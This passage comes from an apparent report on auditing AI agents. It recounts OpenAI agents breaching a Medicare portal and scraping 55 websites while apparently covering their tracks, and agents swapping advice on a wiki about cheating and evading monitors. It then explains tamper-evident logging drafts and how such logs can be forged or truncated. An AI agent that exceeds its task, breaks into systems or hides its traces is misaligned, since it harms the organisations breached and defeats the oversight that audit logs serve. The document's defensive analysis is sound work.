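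OpenAI's staff took the July alert more seriously than Société Générale's staff took most of theirs, and they repaired what they found. But they treated the problem mainly as a fault in one piece of software, which left the agents free to look for another route.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had a better result in one of its own tests, where outside monitoring led to containment within an hour. OpenAI's June alert also came fairly quickly, but nobody there decided to stop the run in response. A company that tests agents could make certain alerts halt the run automatically and require a named person to restart it.

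### Medicare: 83 days from breach to notice

Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, received no alert about the breach and learned of it from an email. On 23 November, the responsible minister tabled almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages in the Australian parliament. They allow a fairly exact timeline, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out.

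| Stage | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | Up to 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| From the email to its first reading | 10 to 11 September | About 36 hours |
| From the first reading to confirmation of the flaw | 11 to 15 September | 4 days |
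| From confirmation to the prime minister's office | 15 to 19 September | 4 days |

According to the documents, the breach occurred between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian Eastern time. Other accounts give the date as 18 June because it was still that day in UTC and in the United States. An investigator who overlooks the time difference may search a server's logs for the wrong day and find nothing.

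OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian health body, it got into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public files. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI described the files as aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and found no sign that the agent had reached patient records.

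OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public, and staff found the message during a daily inbox check. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, rated the incident as low impact and took the portal offline that evening. The agency's head of information security briefed the minister's advisers two days later. Antena 3's *Au acționat ca niște hackeri umani* reported the prime minister's criticism that the message took five days to reach the country's cybersecurity department. That was accurate for the national signals agency, but Services Australia's own security team had read the message on the second day.

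Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone, but now thought it better to send partial information early. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he also said staff had looked for technical contacts because they had seen the breach as a technical matter.

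OpenAI's reason has some merit, because a wrong or vague warning can waste a lot of an agency's time. But the affected organisation holds some of the missing facts and may delete them before it is notified. If an agency deleted its server logs after 60 days, a notice that arrived after 83 days would leave it with no logs to compare with the sender's account. OpenAI could easily have sent an early message asking the agency to preserve its logs for 19 June.

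### What Services Australia could learn from its own logs

Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Services Australia did have logs, and by 18 September its security team was searching them for anything the agent had done beyond what OpenAI had described. The logs were of some use for checking a known incident, though nobody had found it in them during the previous three months.

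Even then, they could not have provided much of what OpenAI told the agency. A web server typically records when a request was made, the address it came from and what it asked for. From that, staff might recognise an attack and perhaps work out which files left the system. They could not tell that the requests came from an AI agent working on a task about medical spending, and if the requests had come through an intermediary, the recorded address would have been someone else's.

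While the log review was still going on, the agency told its minister in a written submission that there was no evidence that anyone had accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials, or had ongoing access. OpenAI's email had listed nearly the same items in nearly the same order. The agency's statement may well be correct, and the resemblance doesn't prove that officials copied it. But a minister could easily have read it as the agency's independent finding, much as Société Générale's middle office mistook Kerviel's explanation for one from the trading assistant.

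On the same day, Services Australia's security chief wrote that he would seek an agreement that OpenAI publish nothing about the breach without mutual consent. If both parties to an incident prefer to keep it quiet, other organisations with the same flaw will not hear about it. The Australian government is considering whether to make reporting such incidents compulsory, and OpenAI has said it would welcome such a requirement.

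OpenAI has since become faster at notifying those affected. It now monitors training in real time, with an alarm for unintended contact with the internet, and Kwon said this had allowed it to tell the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours. By early October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide and was still reviewing about 50 petabytes of old records, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. The review goes back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

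Anthropic told the same hearing that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of an Australian government site. Like OpenAI's notices, that assurance is based on the company's review of its own records, so an organisation that has received no notice can't tell whether the agents left it alone or the company missed something.

### Fifty-five websites and the question of intent

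Outsiders have looked for traces of OpenAI's agents in public places. After a 48-hour investigation, the digital forensics company Asymmetric Security reported on 1 October that the agents had targeted 55 websites between March and 20 September, including those of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Mayo Clinic. Most of the data they collected was public, according to *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026).

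The Indian Express' *How OpenAI’s runaway agents covered their tracks while targeting govt websites* (2026) explains that Asymmetric used only publicly available evidence. Much of the activity had passed through ordinary web services that keep their own records, but the investigators found that some of those records had disappeared or become inaccessible. In other cases, the agents had worked through private accounts and temporary email inboxes, including one set to delete itself after 48 hours. These gaps limit what anyone can conclude about the data the agents took, and the count of 55 probably misses some activity.

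Asymmetric could not establish whether the agents meant to hide anything. Its co-founder Pippa Thompson said it was possible that they were deliberately covering their tracks, but the firm also thought the constraints of a test might explain their behaviour, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government sites*. An agent that needs an email address to open an account might choose a disposable inbox because it is quick to set up, and the missing record would look the same as if the agent had meant to hide its activity.

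OpenAI replied that most of the activity under review involved "routine research tasks", such as reading public web pages to answer questions. According to The Straits Times' *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says*, OpenAI added that its models often use government sites as authoritative sources. It also said it was notifying organisations when it found a possible effect on their systems. The SEC said the agents had not accessed private information. These replies are compatible with Asymmetric's findings, since an agent can begin with a routine question and still go too far, as the one at the Medicare portal did.

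Another group of outside researchers, the Nightingale collective, had better records. It examined a little-used German programming wiki where AI agents had made more than 15,000 edits over about two months and swapped advice on cheating and avoiding human monitors. The wiki was open to public editing, so the researchers could study the changes without OpenAI's help. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher", according to Fortune (2026).

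A name is weak evidence by itself, because anyone can register as "OpenAIResearcher". Reuters provided stronger evidence when it reported that OpenAI officials had known about the episode for weeks without making it public. Outlook Business' *OpenAI agents allegedly hijacked a German programming wiki in May* repeats that account and OpenAI's response that it could not meaningfully comment on findings it had not reviewed. PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents* reports that OpenAI also told Reuters its review had found nothing else as severe or as large as the Hugging Face attack.

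Zainab Ali Majid, another co-founder of Asymmetric, points out that OpenAI has primary access to its agents' reasoning, while the affected organisations hold only some records of their own. The reasoning might show whether an agent opened a self-deleting inbox to avoid detection or because it needed an address. But after METR's discovery of faked entries, outsiders have good reason to ask how OpenAI protected the reasoning transcripts and whether anyone else held a copy from the start.

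## The IETF draft on agent auditing, and how tamper-evident logs work

Outsiders who wanted to know what OpenAI's agents had done in 2026 depended largely on transcripts kept by OpenAI. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes relying less on any one company's records by having the user, the agent and each outside service write their own in a common format. The important records would go into a log that other parties can check for changes.

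The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body behind OAuth and many other internet standards. Mirja Kühlewind of the telecoms company Ericsson and Henk Birkholz of the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT wrote it. It is not a standard, no IETF group has adopted it, and the September 2026 version expires in March 2027. They and Pam Dingle of Microsoft have asked the IETF to set up a working group on agent auditing, according to the IETF's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*. Developers can't yet build compatible software from the draft because its field names are placeholders.

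### One calendar booking in four kinds of record

Suppose the manager asks her assistant to book a meeting with Alice and email her an invitation. Kühlewind and Birkholz would document this with four types of record. An interaction record covers exchanges between a person and an agent, such as instructions, replies, approvals and refusals. An action record covers an operation at the point where it took effect. A delegation record names who gave authority to whom, for what and within what limits. An authorization transition record covers a change in what an agent may do.

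| Time | Type of record | What it would contain |
|---|---|---|
| 09:55 | Authorization transition | The assistant receives its first permission, `calendar.read` |
| 09:58 | Interaction | The manager asks for the meeting and the invitation |
| 09:59 | Interaction | The assistant asks to change the calendar and send mail, and the manager agrees |
| 09:59 | Authorization transition | The assistant now holds `calendar.read`, `calendar.write` and `email.send`, all until 10:30 |
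| 10:00 | Action | The calendar creates the event |
| 10:01 | Delegation | The assistant lets a mail agent use `email.send` until 10:15 |
| 10:02 | Action | The mail service sends the invitation |
| 10:45 | Action | The calendar moves the event to Friday |

In the draft's style, the second authorization transition might look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "authorization_transition",
  "event_id": "auth-002",
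  "parent_id": "int-002",
  "trace_id": "trace-71",
  "actor": { "id": "manager-1042", "type": "user" },
  "trigger": { "type": "user_approval" },
  "previous_state": { "scope": ["calendar.read"] },
  "new_state": {
    "expires_at": "2026-10-05T10:30:00Z",
    "scope": ["email.send", "calendar.write", "calendar.read"]
  },
  "timestamp": "2026-10-05T09:59:00Z"
}
```

Every record from this errand has the same `trace_id`, and this record's `parent_id` points to the event that led to it, the manager's approval. Each request carries these identifiers in either the access token or the HTTP headers, so the calendar and the mail service can include them in their own records. The token's `act` claim still holds the signed delegation chain, and the audit fields hold a simplified copy for tracing.

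OpenAI and Hugging Face matched their records largely by chance, because both had copies of the same stolen credentials. A shared identifier would make such matching routine, but only between parties that cooperate. The agents breaking into Hugging Face were very unlikely to have included one in their requests.

### Which permissions were in force at 10:45?

An auditor can work out an agent's authority at any minute by replaying the authorization transitions in order. If transition $j$ happened at time $t_j$ and produced the set of permissions $N_j$, which expires at $e_j$, the permissions in force at time $t$ are

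$$S(t) = \begin{cases} N_k & \text{if } t < e_k \\ \varnothing & \text{if } t \ge e_k \end{cases} \qquad \text{where } k = \max\{\, j : t_j \le t \,\}$$

The auditor finds the latest transition before the minute in question and checks whether its permissions had expired by then. The delegation record gives the same information for the mail agent.

| Minute | The assistant may | The mail agent may |
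|---|---|---|
| 09:57 | Read the calendar | Do nothing |
| 10:05 | Read and change the calendar, send mail | Send mail |
| 10:20 | Read and change the calendar, send mail | Do nothing |
| 10:45 | Do nothing | Do nothing |

At 10:45, the assistant therefore had no authority to move the meeting. The calendar should have rejected the request, so either it didn't check the expiry time or the token stayed valid after the grant behind it had ended. An ordinary log entry for the move would have looked the same as the one for the booking at 10:00.

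If a transition's `previous_state` field doesn't match the permissions left in force by the transition recorded before it, at least one transition is missing from the records. The token alone can't supply this history because, as Ibrahim and Li point out, its contents stay fixed after the authorization server issues it.

The draft's examples would fail this kind of audit. In the action record, an agent creates a calendar event at 10:00. At 10:01 it gives a second agent permission to send email, although none of the examples shows the first agent holding that permission. The user doesn't approve the change from read to write access to the calendar until 10:02. Kühlewind and Birkholz present these as separate illustrations, but all of them carry the same trace identifier. In a real investigation, the two-minute gap might also come from unsynchronized clocks. The parent references could settle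 the order if the calendar event's record pointed to the approval, but in these examples it doesn't.

### Why each party writes its own record

Kühlewind and Birkholz give the example of a user who asks her agent for a cheap flight. Her agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and she ends up with a business-class ticket that she can't cancel. To claim a refund, she has to establish which of the three agents made the mistake. If her record and the agency's record of the incoming request both specify a cheap fare, but the airline's record shows an order for business class, the mistake happened at the agency. If the agency had kept all the records, it could have changed her request to match the ticket.

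The draft treats the agent as untrusted. A service should record the request as it arrived, not as the agent reports it, and the records should be stored separately from the agent. This separation matters because coding agents can alter logs they have write access to, as Qin, Schmotz and colleagues found in a 2026 preprint.

*memorywire* (2026) defines a format for the operations agents perform on their stored memory. Its software only adds rows to the audit log, but the log is an ordinary database file, so anyone with write access can change or delete rows with another program. The planned remedies include linking the rows with hashes and regularly copying them to storage that doesn't permit deletion.

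Kühlewind and Birkholz are less clear about who writes the action record. In one passage, agents write action records and services write "service records", which are not among the four record types. In another, an action record comes from the boundary where the action took effect, which suggests that the service writes it. A developer who followed the first passage could get action records that only repeat the agent's own account, so the working group would need to settle this.

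The IETF draft also allows shortcuts. One program may act as both the agent and its recorder, or each agent may run its own store and send copies of its records to the agent it is dealing with. The second arrangement, the draft acknowledges, requires more trust in whoever runs the agent. But it leaves the other party with a copy, which is a real improvement if the two parties are independent.

In another individual draft, *AGTP-LOG* (2026), the platform that operates the log signs every entry. The agent doesn't have the signing key, so it can't forge its own trail. The platform could still forge entries, and a company that runs both the agent and the platform would be vouching for its own agent.

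### The hash chain

A signature on each record shows who signed it, but someone could still remove a whole record or replace one with another that the same key has signed. A hash chain makes such changes visible by computing each record's fingerprint from the record and the previous fingerprint together:

$$h_i = H(r_i, h_{i-1})$$

Here $r_i$ is record $i$, $h_i$ is its fingerprint and $H$ is a hash function such as SHA-256. Real fingerprints are too long to compute by hand, so take a toy function that keeps only the last two digits of a sum:

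$$h_i = (r_i + 7h_{i-1}) \bmod 100, \qquad h_0 = 0$$

This example uses four facts from the calendar booking as the records, with each time written as a number. Someone then edits the expiry time from 10:30 to 11:00 to make the 10:45 change look authorised.

| Record | Original number | Original fingerprint | Number after the edit | Fingerprint after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The manager makes her request at 09:58 | 958 | 58 | 958 | 58 |
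| 2. The assistant's permissions expire at 10:30 | 1030 | 36 | 1100 | 06 |
| 3. The calendar creates the event at 10:00 | 1000 | 52 | 1000 | 42 |
| 4. The calendar moves the event at 10:45 | 1045 | 09 | 1045 | 39 |

An auditor who recomputes the second fingerprint gets 06, but the log still contains 36, which reveals the edit. If the editor also changes that fingerprint to 06, the third one no longer matches. With SHA-256, the editor can't avoid this by choosing a different edit, because nobody knows a feasible way to find two records with the same fingerprint.

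However, the editor can also recalculate the remaining fingerprints to the end of the log. They are then 58, 06, 42 and 39, which are all consistent, so no one can detect the change from the log alone. The only protection is a copy of the original last fingerprint somewhere the editor can't reach. If the client's auditor wrote down 09 the evening before, a log that now ends in 39 must have been changed.

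Cutting a log short is even easier. Removing record 4, which shows the meeting being moved, leaves the fingerprints 58, 36 and 52, which still form a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), a system that screens AI agents' genome designs for biosecurity risks, documents both weaknesses in its own audit log. Its verifier can therefore check the log against a final fingerprint and entry count kept elsewhere. The software provides a way to publish these to a second party but doesn't operate such a service, so an administrator can rewrite the chain unless whoever installs the software arranges one.

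The calculation can also include a secret key, so that an editor without the key can't produce new fingerprints that match. This helps against an outsider who gets into the storage, but whoever runs the logging program normally has the key. Schneier and Kelsey addressed part of this problem in an early design for a machine that an attacker may take over. After each entry, the machine replaces its key with a hash of that key and destroys the old one. An attacker who takes over at 10:30 finds only the current key and can't use it to forge earlier entries. Later entries have no such protection. The method therefore suits a machine that starts out trustworthy but may be taken over better than an agent that was never trusted.

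### Proving that one record is among a million

Hash chains are slow to check. If an auditor has only the last fingerprint of a million-record log, the operator has to supply data for each of the 500,000 records after record 500,000 to prove that it belongs to the log.

A Merkle tree shortens the proof by combining hashes in pairs. With four records, the calculation is

$$a_i = H(r_i), \qquad b_1 = H(a_1, a_2), \qquad b_2 = H(a_3, a_4), \qquad R = H(b_1, b_2)$$

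where $R$, the root, serves as the fingerprint of the whole log. To prove that record 3 is in the log, the operator supplies the record with $a_4$ and $b_1$. The auditor computes $a_3$ from the record, combines it with $a_4$ to get $b_2$, and combines $b_1$ with $b_2$. If the result equals the root the auditor already holds, record 3 was in the log when the operator computed that root. Records 1, 2 and 4 can stay private.

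Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. For a million records,

$$\log_2 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 19.9$$

so 20 hashes are enough. At 32 bytes each, they come to 640 bytes. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, built a log of this type with 80 million events. Its proofs were about 3 kilobytes, compared with up to 800 megabytes for a hash chain. One processor core could add 1,750 events a second, most of that time going on signatures, so cost is unlikely to be an obstacle for a company's agents.

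Crosby and Wallach also wanted an auditor who returns later to be able to check that nobody has rewritten the earlier part of the log. Suppose the log had three records at noon and has seven in the evening. The auditor kept the noon root:

$$R_{\text{noon}} = H(b_1, a_3)$$

The operator sends $b_1$, $a_3$, $a_4$ and $c$, where $c$ is the combined hash of records 5 to 7. The auditor first recomputes the noon root from $b_1$ and $a_3$, then computes

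$$R_{\text{evening}} = H(H(b_1, H(a_3, a_4)), c)$$

If both results match the roots the operator published, the first three records are the same in both versions. For a million records, this check takes at most 21 hashes.

A tree can also help with searches. If each point in the tree stores the largest payment below it, an auditor who wants every payment above $1,000 can skip any branch whose largest payment is $1,000 or less. The hashes cover these figures too, so the operator can prove that its list of matching payments is complete. Crosby and Wallach use the same method to let an operator delete old records under agreed rules and prove that it deleted nothing else.

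Tamper-evident logs expose tampering only if someone checks them. Crosby and Wallach define a log as tamper-evident only if every root the operator publishes has some chance of being audited. They suggest that random checks can be enough to catch an operator who tampers regularly. If each alteration has a 10% chance of detection, twenty separate alterations would all escape only about 12% of the time. But a fraud may need only one false approval, and a single alteration would escape 90% of the time.

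### Public logs and the problem of two versions

Certificate Transparency uses Merkle trees to log the certificates that let a browser confirm it has reached the real website. A careless or hacked issuer could give a criminal a certificate for a bank's site. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) explains that public logs don't prevent this, but they let the bank discover it by watching for certificates it never ordered. The log returns a signed timestamp for each certificate it accepts, and browsers are eventually meant to refuse certificates that no log contains.

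Both features would be useful for agents. The manager could watch a log for actions taken in her name that she never requested. And if the calendar rejected any request without a log's receipt, an agent couldn't make the booking without leaving a record. Kühlewind and Birkholz don't require this, but they want important records to reach the log before they leave the organisation's own systems, or as soon as the network allows.

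A dishonest log operator can keep two versions of the log. In the toy example, the operator could show the manager the chain that ends in 09 and the auditor the one that ends in 39. Both would pass every check described so far, because each is internally consistent. Laurie and colleagues therefore conclude that users must treat each log as a trusted third party until someone deploys a remedy.

The known remedies all involve comparing roots. Crosby and Wallach suggest that clients and auditors exchange the roots they receive, or that the operator publishes each root where everyone will see the same value. In *Secure History Preservation through Timeline Entanglement*, Maniatis and Baker (2002) link the logs of organisations that don't trust one another. If the company and its client regularly stored each other's latest root, neither could change last month's entries without contradicting the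 other's log.

Kühlewind and Birkholz describe a transparency log, their term for a public or shared log of this kind, as one that can't show auditors inconsistent histories. The tree alone doesn't ensure this. Their security advice is more cautious. When the stakes justify it, they recommend registering records with several logs and checking that the logs agree.

### Whether a record is authentic, and when it existed

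A transparency log can establish that a record existed by a certain time. The IETF's standard for such services, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (2026), compares registration to notarization. The service checks that a signed statement meets its policy, adds it to the log and issues a receipt. The person who submitted the statement then can't plausibly deny that it existed in that form. Like a notary, the service doesn't usually investigate whether the statement is true.

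Whether the record is authentic, meaning that the right program produced it, is a separate question. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose using attestation to answer it. In the weakest form, the agent only signs its own record. In the strongest form, called remote attestation, a protected component of the computer measures the running software and signs the result. A separate verifier compares the measurements with those of approved software, and the record includes the verifier's conclusion. Someone investigating an accident like PocketOS's could then establish which software and settings were in use, if the measurements covered them.

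An attested record shows that the genuine assistant moved the meeting, but if nobody registered it, the assistant's provider could discard it and the auditor might never find out. If a record is registered without attestation, the log proves that it existed at 10:46, but an impostor program could have written it.

A receipt proves only that a record existed by the time it reached the log. If a record dated 10:00 arrives at 15:00, someone could have rewritten it in the five hours between. An auditor should therefore compare the two times and ask about long delays, though some will have innocent causes such as a lost connection.

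### False entries, missing entries and collusion

A record can be false even if it is authentic and was registered on time. If the assistant writes that the manager approved the Friday meeting when she didn't, attestation will show that the genuine assistant wrote the entry, and the log will preserve it unchanged. Crosby and Wallach say that a malicious client could insert garbage. A hash chain at Société Générale would have preserved all 947 of Kerviel's fictitious offsetting trades.

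An omitted event leaves no trace in the chain. If no program records the change at 10:45, the next entry follows the one for 10:02, and the fingerprints still match. Numbering the entries doesn't help, because the missing event never received a number. Only a separate record, such as the calendar's own, can show that an event is missing.

Kühlewind and Birkholz list three problems that their design does not solve. The first is a hostile service that refuses to record what happened at its boundary. The auditor then has only the agent's side of the exchange, which is the least trusted source in the design. The second is collusion among the operators in every role, which a single company could carry out alone if it ran the agent, the store and the log. The third is alignment, meaning whether the model behind the agent pursues the aims its developers and users intend. Auditors may find an unwanted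 act in the records, but keeping records doesn't make the agent less likely to commit it.

The draft also does not cover enforcement, so an organisation that wants to stop the 10:45 change still needs the calendar to check the assistant's permissions.

### What the audit trail reveals about people

Detailed records of an agent's work can also expose private information about the person it works for and others. The manager's requests to her assistant, for example, may include a client's personal details or confidential plans. If the company registers these requests with an outside log, people who weren't part of the conversation could read them. Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore want the company to be able to register only a hash of the text and keep the text itself under its own control.

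A hash offers weak protection for a message that is easy to guess. Someone who suspects the hidden message is "cancel the meeting with Alice" can hash that sentence and compare the two hashes. Adding a secret random value before hashing prevents this, but the company then has to keep the value for as long as an auditor may need to check the record. The receipt also reveals when an interaction took place, even if nobody can read the message.

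The trace identifier creates a different risk. It lets an auditor connect the calendar's records to the mail service's, but it also lets those services combine their information about the manager. The delegation chain shows an outside firm who was involved earlier, and the parent references show how the work was structured. A competitor that received enough such requests could learn a good deal about how the company operates. Kühlewind and Birkholz note that companies already use similar tracing data to profile accounts, and that attackers use it for reconnaissance.

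The draft suggests encrypting identifiers so that only the auditor can read them, using a different identifier for each service, or replacing the delegation chain with a meaningless code when a request leaves the company. Each option makes the audit depend more on the party that holds the key or the list of codes. If the manager's company replaces the chain with a code and then loses the list, the client can't find out which agent sent the report.

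### Sharif's rival format

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a more concrete format. Raza Sharif, of the security company CyberSecAI, published the first version in March 2026 and a second in August. It is also an individual Internet-Draft with no standing as a standard. The March version defines eleven required fields exactly, so a developer could build software from it today.

| | Kühlewind and Birkholz | Sharif, March version |
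|---|---|---|
| Who writes the records | The user's side, the agent and the services | The agent |
| What connects them | A trace identifier that crosses organisations | A hash chain within one session |
| Changes in permission | A separate type of record | No separate type |
| What users and agents wrote | May appear, though hashes are an option | Only hashes |
| Outside copy | A transparency log, if the auditor needs one | A recommended copy of the session's final hash |

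Each of Sharif's records contains the hash of the record before it, and the last record in a session contains one hash that covers the chain. He recommends storing that final hash in a separate system that only accepts additions. The agent can optionally sign records with its own key. Signatures would stop the storage provider from altering a record unnoticed, but an agent that controls its key could rewrite the session and sign it again before the final hash is stored elsewhere.

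For the calendar booking, Sharif's trail would show that the assistant's call to the calendar at 10:45 succeeded, but not that its permission had run out, unless somebody added that to the record. Because Sharif bans raw inputs and outputs, an auditor also can't read what the assistant asked the calendar to do. The auditor can only confirm the request by hashing a copy the company kept in another system.

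Sharif deals more directly than Kühlewind and Birkholz with people's right to have personal data erased. In Sharif's design, the company replaces the record with a tombstone, which keeps the original's identifier, time and hash but not its content. The next record in the chain contains the hash of the original, not of the tombstone, so Sharif tells validators to accept the mismatch if the tombstone supplies the original hash.

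This makes tombstones a weak point. Anyone with write access can find the original hash in the next record, replace an embarrassing entry with a tombstone and give a privacy request as the reason. The auditor will see that a record is gone but can't tell whether the request was genuine. The chain doesn't protect the tombstone's own text either, so someone could later change the stated reason or type of action. An outside log of deletions, or Crosby and Wallach's proofs of permitted deletion, would reduce the danger.

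Developers have many other formats to choose from. In late November 2026, *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*, the IETF page for the group behind the transparency standard, listed 39 related drafts. More than a dozen concern records of what AI agents do, with names such as "Open Action Record" and "Agent Action Capsule". If the booking agency and the airline chose different formats, the user with the unwanted business-class ticket would still need someone to translate between them.

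## Records as legal evidence: the EU AI Act and the Post Office Horizon case

Companies can ignore the IETF drafts, which aren't binding, but they must obey legislation. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will require automatic logs from AI systems used for certain sensitive purposes, and for decades American brokers have had to protect their electronic records. If a dispute goes to court, a judge or jury has to decide how far to believe a log. In Britain, hundreds of people were convicted based on incorrect accounts from Horizon, the Post Office's computer system.

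### When an agent falls under the high-risk rules

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. Its logging duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which the Act defines mainly by their intended purpose. National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses. AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery, can also be high-risk.

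An agent that ranks job applicants would therefore normally be covered. The manager's assistant, PocketOS's coding agent and the forty purchasing agents would not be, however many systems they can access. The Act also exempts some systems that only do narrow procedural or preparatory work, unless they profile people. If a company sets a general-purpose assistant to rank applicants, Article 25 can make the company the system's provider, with heavier duties than an ordinary user has.

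The logging duties have not started. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### What companies must log and keep

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires that high-risk AI systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks, monitoring the system once it is on the market, and overseeing its operation. Article 12 is more specific only about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Logs for these systems must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a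 match, and the people who verified the result.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* reproduces the Act's definitions of the two parties involved. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer uses it. Articles 19 and 26 require each of them to keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. If an agent runs on the provider's servers, the deployer may control very few of its logs and would need a contract to get the rest.

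Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. The design should also help overseers notice when they are trusting the system too readily. Under Article 26, the deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. In most cases, two people must confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it. For other uses, Article 14 doesn't require any record of whether the overseer read what she approved. Many of the testers in Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts apparently didn't read what they approved.

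### Three things the text does not require

Article 12 does not require tamper-evident logs, so a deployer could keep its logs in an ordinary database that its own administrators can edit. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their behaviour, but it doesn't mention insiders who edit logs. Article 73 offers some protection after a serious incident, because the provider must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause.

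The log also doesn't have to identify whoever delegated the task. The only people Article 12 mentions are those who verify biometric matches, and their role is to check results rather than delegate tasks. A recruitment agent's log might satisfy Article 12's wording without showing which manager told the agent to reject everyone over fifty.

Whether Article 12 covers sub-agents depends on where one AI system ends and another begins, which the Act doesn't settle. If a provider sells a recruitment agent and its helpers as one product, Article 12 plausibly covers them all. If the agent sends applicants' files to another firm's agent, that firm controls the second agent's logs, and the second agent may not be high-risk. Article 25 requires a written agreement between the provider and the suppliers of its components. The agreement could cover access to logs, but the parties may not think to include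 it.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, reads the duty more broadly. It argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough to comply when people and AI share high-risk work, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. This reading has some support in Article 12, which requires traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose". But a company could reasonably reply that the Act lists what the logs must help identify, and that delegation is not on the list.

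### The American rule for brokers

Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is much more explicit about altered records. Until the SEC amended it in 2022, the rule required brokers with electronic records to use storage that nobody could rewrite or erase, known as WORM (write once, read many). According to the SEC, brokers can now use either WORM or an audit trail.

With the second option, staff can change a record as long as the system keeps a time-stamped history of every change and deletion. The history must identify the individual responsible, where there is one. The SEC's *Statement on Final Rule Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements* explains that the system must be able to recreate the original record if someone modifies or erases it.

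| Question | AI Act | Rule 17a-4 with an audit trail |
|---|---|---|
| Which records are covered? | Events relevant to risk, monitoring and operation | Records that brokers must keep under other SEC rules |
| Must the system reveal later changes? | No such requirement | Yes, including deletions |
| Must the record identify a person? | Only those who verify biometric matches | Whoever created, changed or deleted the record, where applicable |
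| Does it cover sub-agents? | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| How long must the company keep it? | At least six months | Three or six years for most records |

WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) notes that the audit-trail requirement applies only to final records. A broker must protect its daily list of purchases and sales, but not every update made during the day. Firms may also identify individuals by codes. A firm could give each AI agent its own code, but an agent that logs in as a trader would appear under the trader's code.

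A company that wants useful evidence would do better to copy the American rule, though a complete history helps only if someone reads it. Société Générale had kept the data on Kerviel's cancelled trades, but nobody was checking it at the time.

### How long to keep personal data

The AI Act sets a minimum period for keeping logs but no maximum. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), however, an organisation may keep personal data only as long as it needs them for a stated purpose. A person can ask the organisation to erase their data, but it can refuse while another law requires it to keep the data or while it needs them for a legal claim.

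Keeping records for six months would have covered the 83 days between the Medicare breach and OpenAI's email, but not the two and a half years over which Kerviel built his positions. Legal disputes can take much longer. Lord Beamish told the House of Lords in March 2026 about people convicted on evidence from Capture, a program that Post Office branches used before Horizon. When he first raised their cases, the Post Office had no information about the program, so campaigners had to piece together how it worked. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records him saying that one of the convicted had died by the time her case was going to the Court of Appeal.

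Keeping everything for decades would be hard to justify under the GDPR and unpleasant for the people concerned, since the log of the manager's assistant is also a fairly complete record of the manager's working day. A sensible compromise is to keep only the identities, times, permissions and hashes for years, and to delete the full text of conversations much sooner. The company then has to suspend deletion as soon as it learns of a dispute, because once the text is gone, no one can tell from a hash what the manager asked for.

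### Horizon and the missing money

Sub-postmasters are mostly self-employed people who run local Post Office branches under contract. From 2000 they kept their accounts on Horizon, which Fujitsu supplied and maintained. An online version replaced the original in 2010. At the end of each accounting period, the sub-postmaster counted the branch's cash and stock, and Horizon compared the count with its own records. For cash, the difference is

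$$D = C - (O + R - P)$$

where $C$ is the cash counted, $O$ the opening balance, $R$ the recorded receipts and $P$ the recorded payments. If $D$ was negative, the branch had a shortfall, and the Post Office expected the sub-postmaster to pay it. Only $C$ came from a physical count. If Horizon had $R$ wrong, the result looked exactly like missing money.

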